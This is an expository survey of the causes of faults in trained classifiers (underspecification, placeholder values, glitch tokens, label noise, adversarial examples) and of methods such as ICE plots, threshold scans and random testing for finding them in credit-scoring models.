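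The general problem is called underspecification, after *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020). Many models can fit the data equally well, and arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices), determine which one training produces. When equally accurate models give the same case different labels, the disagreement is called predictive multiplicity.

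Thin data should make this worse. Suppose each training run estimates the repayment rate in a region from a random half of that region's cases. If the region has four cases, of which three repaid, the estimate is equally likely to be 50% or 100%, so two runs fall on opposite sides of an 80% cutoff half the time. If the region has 400 cases, of which 300 repaid, nearly all estimates are between 71% and 79%, and two runs disagree about 3% of the time.

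Measured disagreement varies widely:

- *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports the share of cases whose label depends on which of many similarly accurate models someone uses. It reached about 50% on one data set but was typically below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images.
- *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a rule of thumb that two independently trained models disagree about as often as each is wrong. For a model with 82% accuracy, that is 18% of cases. Some patients would then get a prediction that depends on the seed.

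These are averages, and neither shows where the disagreement lies. *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (2020) provides more relevant evidence. It trained several boosted-tree models and used their disagreement to recognise inputs from outside the training domain. Disagreement worked far better than total uncertainty, which also includes ambiguity in the data. But the models also disagreed in regions with plenty of training data, because their decision boundaries lay in slightly different places.

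*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) examined explanations of predictions, not the predictions. Changing the model's seed generally altered the explanations more than changing the explanation method's seed on smaller data sets, and less on larger ones. This fits the idea that models vary more when data are limited, but none of these works directly compares disagreement with the number of nearby training cases.

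Models trained from different seeds can agree and still be wrong, because models of the same kind can fill a gap in the training data in the same wrong way. Comparing them can therefore miss a fault they share. In a test by Rocha and colleagues, the training data and the correct form of rule completely determined the answers for 56.3% of the distant inputs, yet groups of neural networks were confidently wrong on these inputs.

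### Missing values, placeholders and other odd codes

A coding error can move an ordinary case into a region with no training data. The effects described below follow from how trees and networks calculate scores, but this doesn't show how often the effects occur in practice.

XGBoost learns during training which branch to follow when a value is missing. If no training case lacked that value, XGBoost has no data for choosing a branch, and the first applicant with a gap gets an arbitrary score. By default, XGBoost treats only NaN, a special code for "not a number", as missing, according to the settings listed on OpenML, a platform for sharing machine-learning experiments. It therefore reads any other placeholder as a real quantity.

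Placeholder numbers for missing data can produce spikes. Suppose a bank records an unknown debt ratio as −999. The loan model from the first section counts this as "at most 40%", so an applicant who earns $51,000 and has unknown debts scores 0.85 and gets the loan. The effect can be far larger in a linear model or a neural network. If each percentage point of debt lowers the log-odds of repayment by 0.05, a ratio of 40 lowers them by 2, but −999 raises them by about 50, which makes repayment look certain.

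Placeholders can also distort the scores of applicants with complete records. Networks usually work on rescaled features, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Suppose real debt ratios average 30 with a standard deviation of 10. If 1% of the records contain the placeholder −999, the standard deviation rises to about 103, and the range from 10 to 50 shrinks from four standard deviations to about 0.4. For a given change in debt ratio to affect the score as much as before, the score has to change about ten times as fast with the rescaled feature.

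**Unseen categories.** One common scheme gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest. An occupation that first appears after training may get zeros in every column, a combination no training case had. Another scheme numbers the categories. A tree then treats new occupation 57 like its numerical neighbours, even if their order means nothing. A third scheme, common in neural networks, represents each category by a separate list of numbers fitted during training. A category that never appears in training keeps its starting numbers.

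**Rounding.** Rounded incomes in the training data could explain the loan model's strip of low scores between $50,000 and $50,400. If the data give incomes in whole thousands, no training case lies between the two thresholds, so the training procedure fits only their combined effect, a rise of 0.01. One tree may have lowered the score too far, and a later tree may have corrected it at a slightly different threshold. The strip starts to affect applicants' scores when the bank switches to exact incomes.

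Chandra and colleagues state that every glitch in a tree ensemble needs thresholds on the same feature from two different trees, as in this strip. That is true only if no branch splits on the same feature twice. A single tree also has a glitch if it gives 0.8 up to one threshold, 0.3 between that threshold and the next, and 0.8 above the second.

**Unit changes.** If a system starts sending income in dollars to a model that expects thousands, a tree ensemble treats everyone as being in its top income range, so the scores are wrong but not extreme. The first section's smooth loan curve, 1/(1 + e^(−(x − 50))), gives an applicant earning $45,000 a score of 0.007 when x is correctly entered as 45, but practically 1 when x is entered as 45,000. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) shows that the theorem of Hein and colleagues also applies when only some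 of the inputs grow, so a unit error in one feature can be enough to make a ReLU network overconfident.

### Glitch tokens in language models

Large language models have a well-documented version of the unseen-category problem. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, then scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. Some tokens hardly ever appear in the training text, so training barely adjusts their embeddings. Researchers use the term "glitch tokens" for tokens that cause abnormal output. The term is unrelated to the three-input glitches of Chandra and colleagues.

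*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 answered sensibly when asked about the game studio Nitrome. When the questioner wrote "TheNitrome" without a space, the text became a single token and the model talked about curry dishes. Li and colleagues tested seven models and 182,517 tokens from three vocabularies. They asked each model to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters, and found 7,895 tokens (4.3%) for which a model failed at least one task.

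Testing every token is slow, so researchers look for likely candidates first. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) look for tokens with unusual embeddings, such as very small ones, then prompt the model to repeat them. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) look for tokens that the model is uncertain about repeating. From a starting token, their program estimates the uncertainty for the 32 nearest neighbours, measures it for the 8 with the highest estimates, and continues from the most uncertain one. They count a token as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it with each of three different prompts. Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens tested were glitch tokens.

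Newer models still have the problem. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite reports of it in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They tested the entire vocabularies of ten other models, and between 11.86% and 19.50% of tokens failed at least one of the three tasks. These rates probably overstate the share of poorly trained tokens, because a model can also miscount the characters in a familiar word. Depending on the model, 15% to 29% of the failing tokens failed only the counting task.

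One repair is to stop the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, from forming glitch tokens. When Tang and colleagues tried this on two models, it fixed 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 10% and 6% of the normal ones, because the tokenizer builds longer normal tokens from some of the glitch tokens. GlitchPatch does not change the tokenizer. It searches in advance for a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text as the glitch token, then substitutes that sequence whenever the glitch token appears.

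This substitution fixed an average of 85.10% of the glitch tokens without breaking any normal ones. The best of three earlier methods, all of which need access to the model's internals, fixed 70.73%. On practical tasks with text containing glitch tokens, such as copying it exactly, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. The text is identical before and after the substitution, so most of the failures must come from the token that represents it, which supports the thin-data explanation.

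### Does missing data cause most glitches?

The evidence is much weaker for glitches in tree ensembles. Chandra and colleagues suspect that missing data cause most of them, but there appears to be no published test of this.

Their counts can't settle the question. Only 281 of the 5,440 robustness violations in the previous section's table had no pair of training cases nearby. But these are robustness violations, not glitches, and the search covered only the surroundings of test points, which tend to lie where data are plentiful. Of the two web spam models, the one with far more violations of this kind had no glitches.

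Most of the input space is empty, so even glitches scattered at random would mostly land in empty regions. Finding most glitches there would therefore not show that a lack of data causes them. A fair test would compare the rate of glitches in empty and well-covered regions of similar size with similar numbers of thresholds.

An experiment could test whether missing data causes the glitches. A researcher would generate artificial data from a known rule in which raising any feature never lowers the probability, so that every glitch is a fault. They would then train tree ensembles with several seeds, find their glitches, and add correctly labelled cases around them. A control group of models would get the same number of extra cases elsewhere. After retraining, the researcher would search the whole surface again, since new data can move a glitch instead of removing it. If the targeted cases removed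 most of the glitches and the control cases did not, the conjecture would hold for that kind of data. If most glitches survived in regions now full of correct examples, missing data could not be their main cause.

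## How do mislabelled training points produce spikes, and what other causes are proposed?

Faults also arise where training data is plentiful if some of the labels are wrong, a problem known as label noise. A classifier interpolates when it fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones.

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 applicants with similar incomes and debts who all repaid their loans, but a clerk entered one of them as a default. A classifier that interpolates, meaning it fits every training point exactly, has to predict default for that applicant and repayment for the others. Its repayment score must fall and recover within the distance between neighbouring applicants, which produces a spike. The training method determines how wide the spike is.

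Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, compare several methods, the simplest of which copies the label of the nearest training example. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, about 1% of inputs will be closest to a mislabelled example, however much data there is. Another method connects neighbouring examples into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, and makes the score change linearly across each one. In a triangle with one mislabelled corner, this method predicts the wrong label over a quarter of the area. That share halves with each added feature, so with ten features it is about 1 in 1,000, while the nearest-example rule would mislabel roughly a tenth of the same shape.

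The spikes can be narrower still if the classifier takes a weighted vote among neighbours and an example's weight grows without limit as the input approaches it. For example, if there are two features and the weight is one over the square root of the distance, nine correctly labelled neighbours, each one unit away from the input, have a total weight of 9. A mislabelled example outweighs them only when the input is within 1/81 of a unit of it. With 99 such neighbours, that distance shrinks to 1/9,801 of a unit.

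Averages of trees can interpolate too. Belkin and colleagues describe a forest in which each tree puts its threshold at a random place between two neighbouring examples with different labels. With one feature and very many trees, the average score follows a straight line from one example to the other. If a mislabelled example has correctly labelled neighbours at distance g on both sides, the score goes from 0 to 1 and back over a width of 2g, which is a glitch of magnitude 1/(2g). XGBoost's default settings make this less likely, since they normally prevent a single example from having its own leaf.

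### Small in total, but near every input

Belkin and colleagues prove a theorem about how these wrong regions change as the training set grows. They compare an interpolating classifier with the best possible one, which gives every input its more probable label. The theorem assumes that the data cover a bounded region with no gaps and that every input has some chance of a wrong label. It also assumes that the classifier is consistent, meaning that its disagreements with the best possible classifier become negligible as data accumulate. The weighted vote is consistent if the number of voting neighbours grows at the right rate.

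The wrong regions then shrink towards 0% of all cases. But for any given distance, a large enough training set puts every input within that distance of a wrong region, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. To prove this, Belkin and colleagues cover the input space with a finite number of small neighbourhoods. With enough data, each neighbourhood almost certainly contains a mislabelled example, and an interpolating classifier is wrong there because it fits every training label.

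The numbers are easy to work out for one neighbourhood. If it holds 0.1% of the data and 1% of labels are wrong, each training example has a chance of 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 of being both inside it and mislabelled. The chance that at least one of n examples is both is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ:

| Training examples | Chance of a mislabelled example in the neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
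| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

If 1,000 such neighbourhoods make up the data set, then with a million examples there is a 96% chance that every neighbourhood contains a mislabelled one. More data can so make a classifier more accurate on average while also bringing a wrong answer closer to every input. The next section explains why random test inputs rarely land in the wrong regions.

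In this theorem, a label is "wrong" if it is not the more probable one, so the noise includes more than clerical errors. When 84% of applicants repay, the 16% who default count as noise even if every record is accurate. A credit model that interpolated the training data would have spikes around all the defaulters.

### Experiments with wrong labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The adversarial error is the share of test cases for which such a change exists within a stated distance. Researchers estimate it with a search program, which may miss some of these changes.

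*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for how much data guarantees a high adversarial error. The formula applies only when each neighbourhood contains a single true class. For 1,000 equally common neighbourhoods, 1% noise and 95% certainty, it gives (1,000/0.01) × ln(1,000/0.05), or about 990,000 examples, which agrees with the calculation above.

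They then tested the idea on artificial data. They made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to either one handwritten 0 or one handwritten 1 from MNIST, and flipped some of the labels. They tried to train a network to fit every label, then measured its error on ordinary test images and on adversarial examples that changed each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. When the pixel noise was weak, the images of each digit were nearly identical, so the network could not fit the wrong labels and both errors stayed low. When the noise was stronger, the network fitted every label, and for some rates of wrong labels the adversarial error jumped while the ordinary test error stayed close to zero.

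Most of the adversarial examples clustered, in the network's internal representation, around mislabelled training images of the opposite class. There were far fewer adversarial examples at training step 20, when the network had fitted only the correct labels, than at step 160, when it had fitted the wrong ones too.

Sanyal and colleagues also gave random labels to 15% of the full MNIST training set. An ordinary network fitted all the labels. A network trained to withstand worst-case changes did not fit 997 of them, and 994 of those were among the randomised ones. But the robust network must still have fitted most of the wrong labels, because the training set has at least 50,000 images, so at least 7,500 had random labels, and only about a tenth of those would be right by chance.

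### How much does ordinary label noise explain?

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed the requirement that each neighbourhood contain a single class. Let N be the number of neighbourhoods of radius ρ/2 needed to cover the data, η the share of wrong labels and δ the accepted chance of failure. If the training set has at least

(8N/η) × ln(2N/δ)

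examples, every classifier that interpolates it has an adversarial error of at least 25% for changes of size ρ.

The number of examples required, N, grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, changes of up to 0.2 are allowed in every feature, 1% of labels are wrong and δ is 5%. Two features then require about 140,000 examples, five require 29 million and ten require 155 billion. For MNIST's 784 pixels, Paleka and Sanyal give a rough estimate of at least 10^784 examples, and a more exact count of neighbourhoods still gives more than 10^550. Yet wrong labels visibly raised the adversarial error with only 50,000 MNIST images.

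Paleka and Sanyal show that a tighter proof would not close the gap, by constructing data for which some classifier fits exponentially many noisy examples and still has almost no adversarial error. They attribute the gap to the way networks are trained, which they say makes each wrong label cause more adversarial error than it has to. In their illustration, all the data lie on a line in a plane. One classifier gives the wrong label only in a tiny interval around each mislabelled point. Another has a T-shaped wrong region at each of these points, with a stem that meets the line at the mislabelled point and a head that spreads out above the line. Many correctly labelled points lie just below the head, so a small upward move gives them the wrong label.

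Paleka and Sanyal's experiments with human errors weaken the case that label noise explains real vulnerability. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Three people had labelled each picture, and their majority vote was wrong for about 9% of CIFAR-10 and 40% of CIFAR-100. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to interpolate the human labels, the original clean labels, and labels with the same rate of uniformly random errors. Random errors increased the adversarial error more than human errors did on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on clean labels.

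The likely reason is that people tend to mislabel unusual pictures. Few other pictures resemble these, so a wrong label on one affects few others, whereas a random error is more likely to fall among typical pictures. Paleka and Sanyal found that the mislabelled pictures were harder to classify correctly for a network that had not trained on them, a sign that they were unusual. Experiments that flip labels at random therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary labelling mistakes.

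### Accurate models with very sharp spikes

In *Mind the spikes* (2023), Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues ask when a model that predicts quantities can fit noise and still predict well. They prove that, for a broad class of smooth models with a fixed number of features, a model that fits the noise without being much steeper than the smoothest fit of its kind keeps a minimum excess error, however much data it has. A much steeper model can avoid this error. Haas and colleagues call such models "spiky-smooth" because they add a smooth function, which follows the true pattern, to a set of very narrow spikes. Each spike makes up the difference between the smooth function and one noisy training value.

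They built a network of this kind by adding a tiny, fast sine wave, about 0.014 high, to each unit's ReLU function. They trained it on 15 noisy points placed around a circle. A standard ReLU network passed through all 15 points with broad bumps and predicted poorly between them. The altered network also passed through all 15 but returned to the smooth curve between them, and its test error was close to the lowest possible. When they removed the sine waves after training, the smooth part remained.

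The network with the spikes has the lower test error, although its response surface is far more erratic. This is an extreme case of good accuracy hiding faults. However, it required a specially designed network, and Haas and colleagues prove that ordinary, very wide ReLU networks do not behave this way when they predict quantities from a fixed number of features. Classifiers can fit noise harmlessly under a wider range of conditions, because an error in the score changes the label only if it moves the score across the cutoff.

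### Faults without wrong labels

Correctly labelled training points can also affect the shape of the response surface. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) analyses a linear model that predicts a quantity from one informative direction and d uninformative ones, with no prior information about which is which. In the simplest case, the model is trained on a single example whose label is 1, so its weights are a multiple of that example's features.

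Suppose d is 1,000 and the informative direction has 100 times the variance of each other direction. With the best possible multiple, the mean squared error on new cases is 0.09, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. But on the training example, the model predicts 10 instead of 1. The informative direction contributes 0.91 of this, and the uninformative ones contribute 9.09 because the weights match this example's values exactly. A new case's uninformative values match the weights only by chance and typically shift the prediction by 0.29. An attacker who adds the training example's uninformative values to a new case shifts the prediction by 9.09, and adding a tenth of those values still shifts it by 0.91.

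The training example thus has the same effect on the model as an adversarial example, without label noise or interpolation. Because the model is linear, its response surface is a tilted plane that is unexpectedly steep in one direction but has no spikes. This account therefore explains robustness violations but not glitches.

Damaged features produce another kind of fault. In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, Karr and Ruane (2026) trained a Bayes classifier, a small neural network, a decision tree and a random forest to tell which of three viruses a 101-base DNA fragment came from. With intact training data, the four classifiers correctly identified roughly 74% to 86% of 6,000 validation fragments. Karr and Ruane then gave each base in the training fragments some probability of being replaced by a different one, kept the labels correct, and retrained the classifiers.

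Accuracy fell steadily as this probability rose, then collapsed near 0.75 for all four classifiers, which began to label almost everything as adenovirus. Karr and Ruane had not foreseen the collapse, but the number of bases in DNA can explain where it happened. DNA has four bases, so if each of the other three is an equally likely replacement, a probability of 0.75 makes all four equally likely at every position, and the training fragments contain no information about the virus.

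This kind of damage made the response surface flatter instead of spikier. Neighbouring fragments received the same label more often, and the four classifiers agreed more often because they were wrong in the same way. Checking only for robustness violations or disagreement between models would have suggested that the classifiers had improved.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that adversarial examples come from faint patterns in images that people do not notice but that do predict the class. Because these patterns improve accuracy, a network trained only for accuracy is likely to use them. A small change to an image can replace one class's faint patterns with another's, which changes the network's answer even though people see no difference.

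The best evidence comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered images slightly so that a network assigned each one to a different class, then relabelled each image as that class. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained only on these images did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The small alterations must have contained information that holds for real images, which errors confined to the first network could not have supplied.

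On this view, a robustness violation is a mismatch between the evidence people use and the evidence the classifier uses. The view also explains why one adversarial example often fools several networks, since they can learn the same faint patterns from similar data. It does not explain a narrow spike that appears in one model but not in another trained on the same data.

### Classes that take up too much of the input space

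Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric cause. For each class, they consider the region of inputs that a network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. If this region extends in almost every direction, it passes close to almost every image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the region.

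In their simplified model, the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 picture. The squared distance from a random input to the region, measured only along the directions in which the region has no extent, averages (3,072 − d)/6. That is about 510 if d is 10 and only 2 if d is 3,060. The average squared distance between two random inputs is 512.

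To measure real networks, they started from random pixels and adjusted them until the network assigned the chosen class a probability above 0.9. They repeated this many times and calculated how many directions the resulting images varied in. If λⱼ is the variance in direction j, the measure is (Σλⱼ)²/Σλⱼ², which equals the number of directions when all the variances are equal. The measure was about 3,060 for a standard network with 94.78% accuracy and no resistance to attack, and about 10 for real pictures of a single class.

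In a comparison of 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower values, down to about 250. In the most robust networks, a few classes had values around 100, and some of the inputs generated for those classes looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. Nearly all the other generated inputs looked like noise. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, a meaningless string of letters had a region about as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

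These measurements establish that networks confidently classify a vast range of meaningless inputs. They are weaker evidence about the cause of adversarial examples. Random pixels vary equally in all 3,072 directions, so if a tiny adjustment is enough to bring a fragile network's score to 0.9, the adjusted inputs will still vary in nearly all of those directions. Reaching 0.9 on a robust network takes larger adjustments, which leave less of the original noise. The link between robustness and the measured dimension may therefore come partly from the sampling method. Strictly, every such region in a continuous network has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change in any direction keeps an input's score above 0.9.

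Salvatore and colleagues dispute Ilyas and colleagues' account, arguing that robust networks shrink the whole region as well as ignoring particular features. The two ideas may be compatible, though, since a network that stopped relying on faint patterns would also need larger changes to the input before it assigned noise to a class.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose a related explanation in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They argue that during training, the decision boundary first settles very close to the thin sheet of input space that contains real images, then bulges slightly to put each training image on the correct side. A short step off the sheet is then enough to cross the boundary. Paleka and Sanyal point out that the T-shaped regions they describe have the same property.

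### Telling the explanations apart

The accounts differ in where they place the faults and in what should happen if someone corrects the wrong labels and retrains:

| Proposed cause | Where the faults should lie | After correcting the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised wrong labels | Around particular training points | Most disappear |
| Predictive features people cannot see | In similar directions for many inputs and several networks | They remain |
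| Oversized class regions | Close to almost every input, including random noise | They remain |

The clustering that Sanyal and colleagues observed fits the first row. But they conclude that removing label noise does not make a network robust, and Paleka and Sanyal's clean-label results support this. So in image networks, wrong labels add to a vulnerability that mostly has other causes. Sanyal and colleagues suspect that one cause is a preference for overly simple decision boundaries. They trained one network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and merged its answers into broader groups, and it had a lower adversarial error than a network trained directly on the broad groups.

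Wrong labels are a more plausible cause of isolated spikes, especially when there are few features, because Paleka and Sanyal's guarantee then requires only a realistic amount of data. However, all the experiments on adversarial error described here used neural networks, so the share of glitches in tree ensembles caused by label noise is unknown.

An investigator can test whether nearby training cases caused a spike by removing those that carry its label and retraining with the same seed. If the spike disappears, and removing other cases does not have the same effect, the nearby cases probably caused it. The investigator still has to check whether their labels are wrong, because a rare but correctly labelled case can produce the same kind of spike.

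## What do response plots and random inputs reveal, and what do they miss?

Retraining without nearby cases can help explain a spike, but someone has to find the spike first. The simplest way to look for one is sensitivity analysis, which means inventing inputs and checking how the classifier scores them. For one feature, it has four steps:

1. Take a real case, such as an applicant who earns $45,000 and has debts at 30% of income.
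2. Choose a feature and a list of values for it, such as 20 incomes from $0 to $200,000.
3. Make one copy of the case for each value, changing only that feature, and score every copy.
4. Plot the scores against the values.

Varying two features works the same way, except that 20 values of each make 400 copies and the plot is a surface instead of a curve.

### Individual curves and averages

The curve from step 4 is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing one for every case in the data. The older partial dependence plot shows only the average of these curves. For each value v of the chosen feature, the analyst gives v to all n cases and averages their scores:

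PD(v) = (1/n) Σ s(v, cᵢ)

Here cᵢ stands for the other features of case i, which keep their real values.

An average can hide a fault completely. Suppose two applicants have these scores:

| Income | Applicant A | Applicant B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50,000 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| $50,000 to $50,400 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Above $50,400 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With a cutoff of 0.80, A is refused a loan inside the strip, while B gets a loan only there. The partial dependence plot is a flat line at 0.70.

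Goldstein and colleagues produced the same effect with a trained model. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose with a feature for about half of the cases and fell equally steeply for the rest, then fitted boosted trees to the data. The partial dependence plot suggested that the feature hardly mattered, but the ICE curves clearly rose or fell.

A fault that affects few cases can also vanish from the average. A drop of 0.30 for 1% of the cases lowers the average by only 0.003. The ICE plot still contains the drop, though it may be hard to see among thousands of overlapping curves. Goldstein and colleagues suggest shifting the curves so that they all start at the same height, or plotting their slopes. They also put a dot on each curve at the case's real value. Invented inputs far from the dot may not resemble any real case.

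This second problem affects partial dependence plots too. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) gives an example with two features that are almost equal in every real case. To compute the average score when the first feature is 0.3, the analyst pairs 0.3 with every observed value of the second, from about 0 to about 1. Most of these pairs lie far from the data, where the model's scores are unreliable. Averaging only the real cases near 0.3 avoids this but mixes the effects of the two features.

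Apley's solution is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot. The analyst divides the feature's range into intervals, moves each case's value from the bottom of its interval to the top, and records the change in score. The invented inputs stay close to real cases because each value stays within its interval. The analyst then averages the changes within each interval, adds up the averages from left to right, and shifts the curve so that its mean is zero.

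However, an ALE plot can miss a fault that lies inside one interval. For applicants with light debts, the loan model from the first section scores 0.84 at $48,000 and 0.85 at $52,000, with a strip of low scores in between. If one interval covers that whole range, the plot shows only a rise of 0.01. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based prediction method, uses 20 intervals per feature with boundaries at quantiles, so each holds about the same number of cases. Such intervals are widest where data are thin. ALE plots are also averages, so opposite effects can still cancel.

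### A search of a credit model

Hall (2019) used response plots to plan a search for extreme scores. He used the same 30,000 Taiwanese card customers as in the first section, but a different XGBoost ensemble, with monotonicity constraints on all 23 features. For example, a longer payment delay can never lower the predicted probability of default, and a larger payment can never raise it. Hall chose the direction of each constraint from the sign of the feature's correlation with default, but some of the correlations were tiny. The correlation for the oldest bill was −0.005, which is weak support for a rule that a larger bill never raises the predicted risk.

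In the partial dependence plot for the latest repayment status, the average predicted probability of default jumped from 0.261 with a one-month delay to 0.557 with a two-month delay. It then stayed almost level up to ten months, although the longest delay in the data was eight months. Few customers had delays of more than two months, so the model had little data for distinguishing among those delays.

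Hall also scored the test customers with this status missing. The average predicted risk fell to 0.165, slightly below the 0.175 for customers who had paid on time. The model could not have learned this from its training data, which had no missing values. If the bank's system can ever send a missing status, this is probably the most serious fault the plots revealed, because a customer could lower their predicted risk by hiding a late payment.

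Hall next drew ICE curves for eleven customers, from the lowest predicted probability to the highest. The curve with the largest swing belonged to a 24-year-old woman near the 90th percentile. She had a credit limit of 40,000 Taiwan dollars, was two months late and had made recent payments of 1,326 and 1,355. Her score was 0.595, and she defaulted.

Hall started the search from this customer and varied the four features with the most extreme Shapley values, which divide a score among the features. The four features were the latest repayment status, the status two months earlier and the two latest payments. Combining ten values of each feature gave 10,000 invented versions of the customer. The highest score was 0.609, for versions with delays of at least five months at both dates and no payments. The lowest was 0.027, for versions with a perfect repayment status and payments of hundreds of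 thousands of dollars.

Hall and Burt's primer includes a plot from a search of this kind. They report that low payments in the two most recent months led to strikingly high probabilities of default.

### Are the high scores a fault?

Hall's numbers do not show a logical error. The highest score in the search was only 0.014 above the customer's real score, and the effect is in the direction the bank would expect. The constraints also rule out glitches.

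Hall's surfaces may overstate the influence of low payments. For each pair of payments, the height is the maximum score over all 100 combinations of the two repayment statuses, so the peak at zero payments belongs to a customer who is also many months late. A two-month delay alone brings the average test customer's score to 0.557, so the delays probably account for most of the height. Plotting only the maximum also hides any combination for which the score drops.

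The grid is too coarse to show how ordinary payments affect the score. Its first value above zero for the latest payment is about 105,700 Taiwan dollars, more than twice this customer's credit limit, while 75% of customers paid 5,006 or less. The surface therefore shows only her scores for paying nothing and for paying sums she could hardly owe. To test the effect of low payments, an analyst would keep her real repayment statuses and compute her score for payments between zero and a few thousand dollars.

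Hall identified a more likely fault. When the repayment status was bad, very large payments did little to reduce the predicted risk, even where they exceeded the credit limit. A customer who has paid that much can hardly be in default. But customers with this combination of values are unlikely to exist, so the error may never affect anyone.

### Grids and thresholds

Hall's plotting program uses 20 values by default. On a feature scaled from 0 to 1, 20 evenly spaced values are about 0.053 apart. A glitch 0.001 wide at a random position therefore has about a 2% chance (0.001/0.053) of containing one of them. Guaranteeing that a value falls inside the glitch takes about 1,000 evenly spaced values.

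A search is less likely to find a fault that depends on several features. Suppose a fault covers 1% of the range of each of four features. With ten values per feature, as in Hall's search, the chance that at least one value falls within the fault's range is about 10% for each feature and 0.01% for all four together, so the 10,000 rows would almost certainly miss it.

For a continuous classifier, a known Lipschitz constant L limits what a grid can miss. If two neighbouring grid points are h apart and score a and b, the score between them cannot exceed

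(a + b + Lh)/2

With L = 2 and 20 values, the limit is 0.053 above the average of a and b. With L = 250, the limit is above 1, so it doesn't exclude any output.

A tree ensemble's score changes only at the trees' thresholds, so an analyst can scan it completely along a line. To scan one feature, the analyst sorts all its thresholds and scores one value between each pair of neighbours and one beyond each end, which takes m + 1 scores for m different thresholds. In the loan model, three incomes are enough for an applicant with light debts, such as $49,000, $50,200 and $51,000. Their scores are 0.84, 0.76 and 0.85, so the scan finds the strip that a 20-point grid would probably miss. The same method works along a slanted line between two real cases, because each comparison in a tree changes its result at most once along the line.

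The scan takes little enough computation to be practical for large models. The credit model in the first section has at most 9,450 thresholds over 24 features, so scanning every feature for one customer requires at most 9,474 scores. Scanning all 8,940 validation customers requires about 85 million scores, which an ordinary computer can compute.

But this covers only inputs that differ from a real customer in one feature. If the 9,450 thresholds were spread evenly over the features, they would divide the whole input space into about 10^62 boxes. That is too many to score, so exact searches of the whole surface use solvers instead.

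### Random inputs and what a clean run proves

Random testing requires no plan. A program repeatedly draws a random value for every feature and scores the result. Hall and Burt recommend this to people who do not know where to start, because it can expose unexpected bugs in the software or the mathematics. A crash, a probability above 1 or a score of "not a number" is wrong for any input, so the program can detect it.

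Spikes are harder to recognise, because a random applicant who falls in the loan model's strip might score 0.76, which looks unremarkable without the scores on either side. Random inputs therefore reveal few spikes unless the tester also scores their neighbours or has a rule to check.

Suppose 10,000 independent random inputs produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 0.0003, so the failure rate is at most about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. For n inputs with no failures, the limit is roughly 3/n.

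The limit applies only to the distribution the program draws from, which may have little in common with real cases. In Hall's random test, the latest payment ranged from 0 to about 1.16 million Taiwan dollars and the one before it from 0 to about 1.62 million, with all amounts equally likely. At least half of the real customers paid no more than 5,006 and 5,000, respectively. Independent draws from Hall's ranges would produce two payments that low about once in 75,000 tries, so a run of 10,000 that found no errors would probably not include a single such case.

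Another problem with Hall's test is that its draws are not independent. The program resets the random-number generator before filling each column, so every feature in a row gets the same relative position in its range. In the first row, all six repayment statuses are 9.70. The million rows without missing values therefore lie on a single line through the 23-dimensional input space. A threshold scan would have found every score on that line with far fewer inputs, and the formula for the failure rate gives no information about the space around it.

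Hall's second set of a million rows had values missing at random, so the inputs no longer lay on the line. The model's scores for these rows ranged from 0.001 to 0.994. The three rows with the lowest scores were all missing the latest repayment status, which fits the fault in the partial dependence plot.

### Why random noise fails in many dimensions

A tester can stay closer to real data by adding random noise to real cases. This works reasonably well with a few features but badly with thousands, because a random step then moves very little along any given direction.

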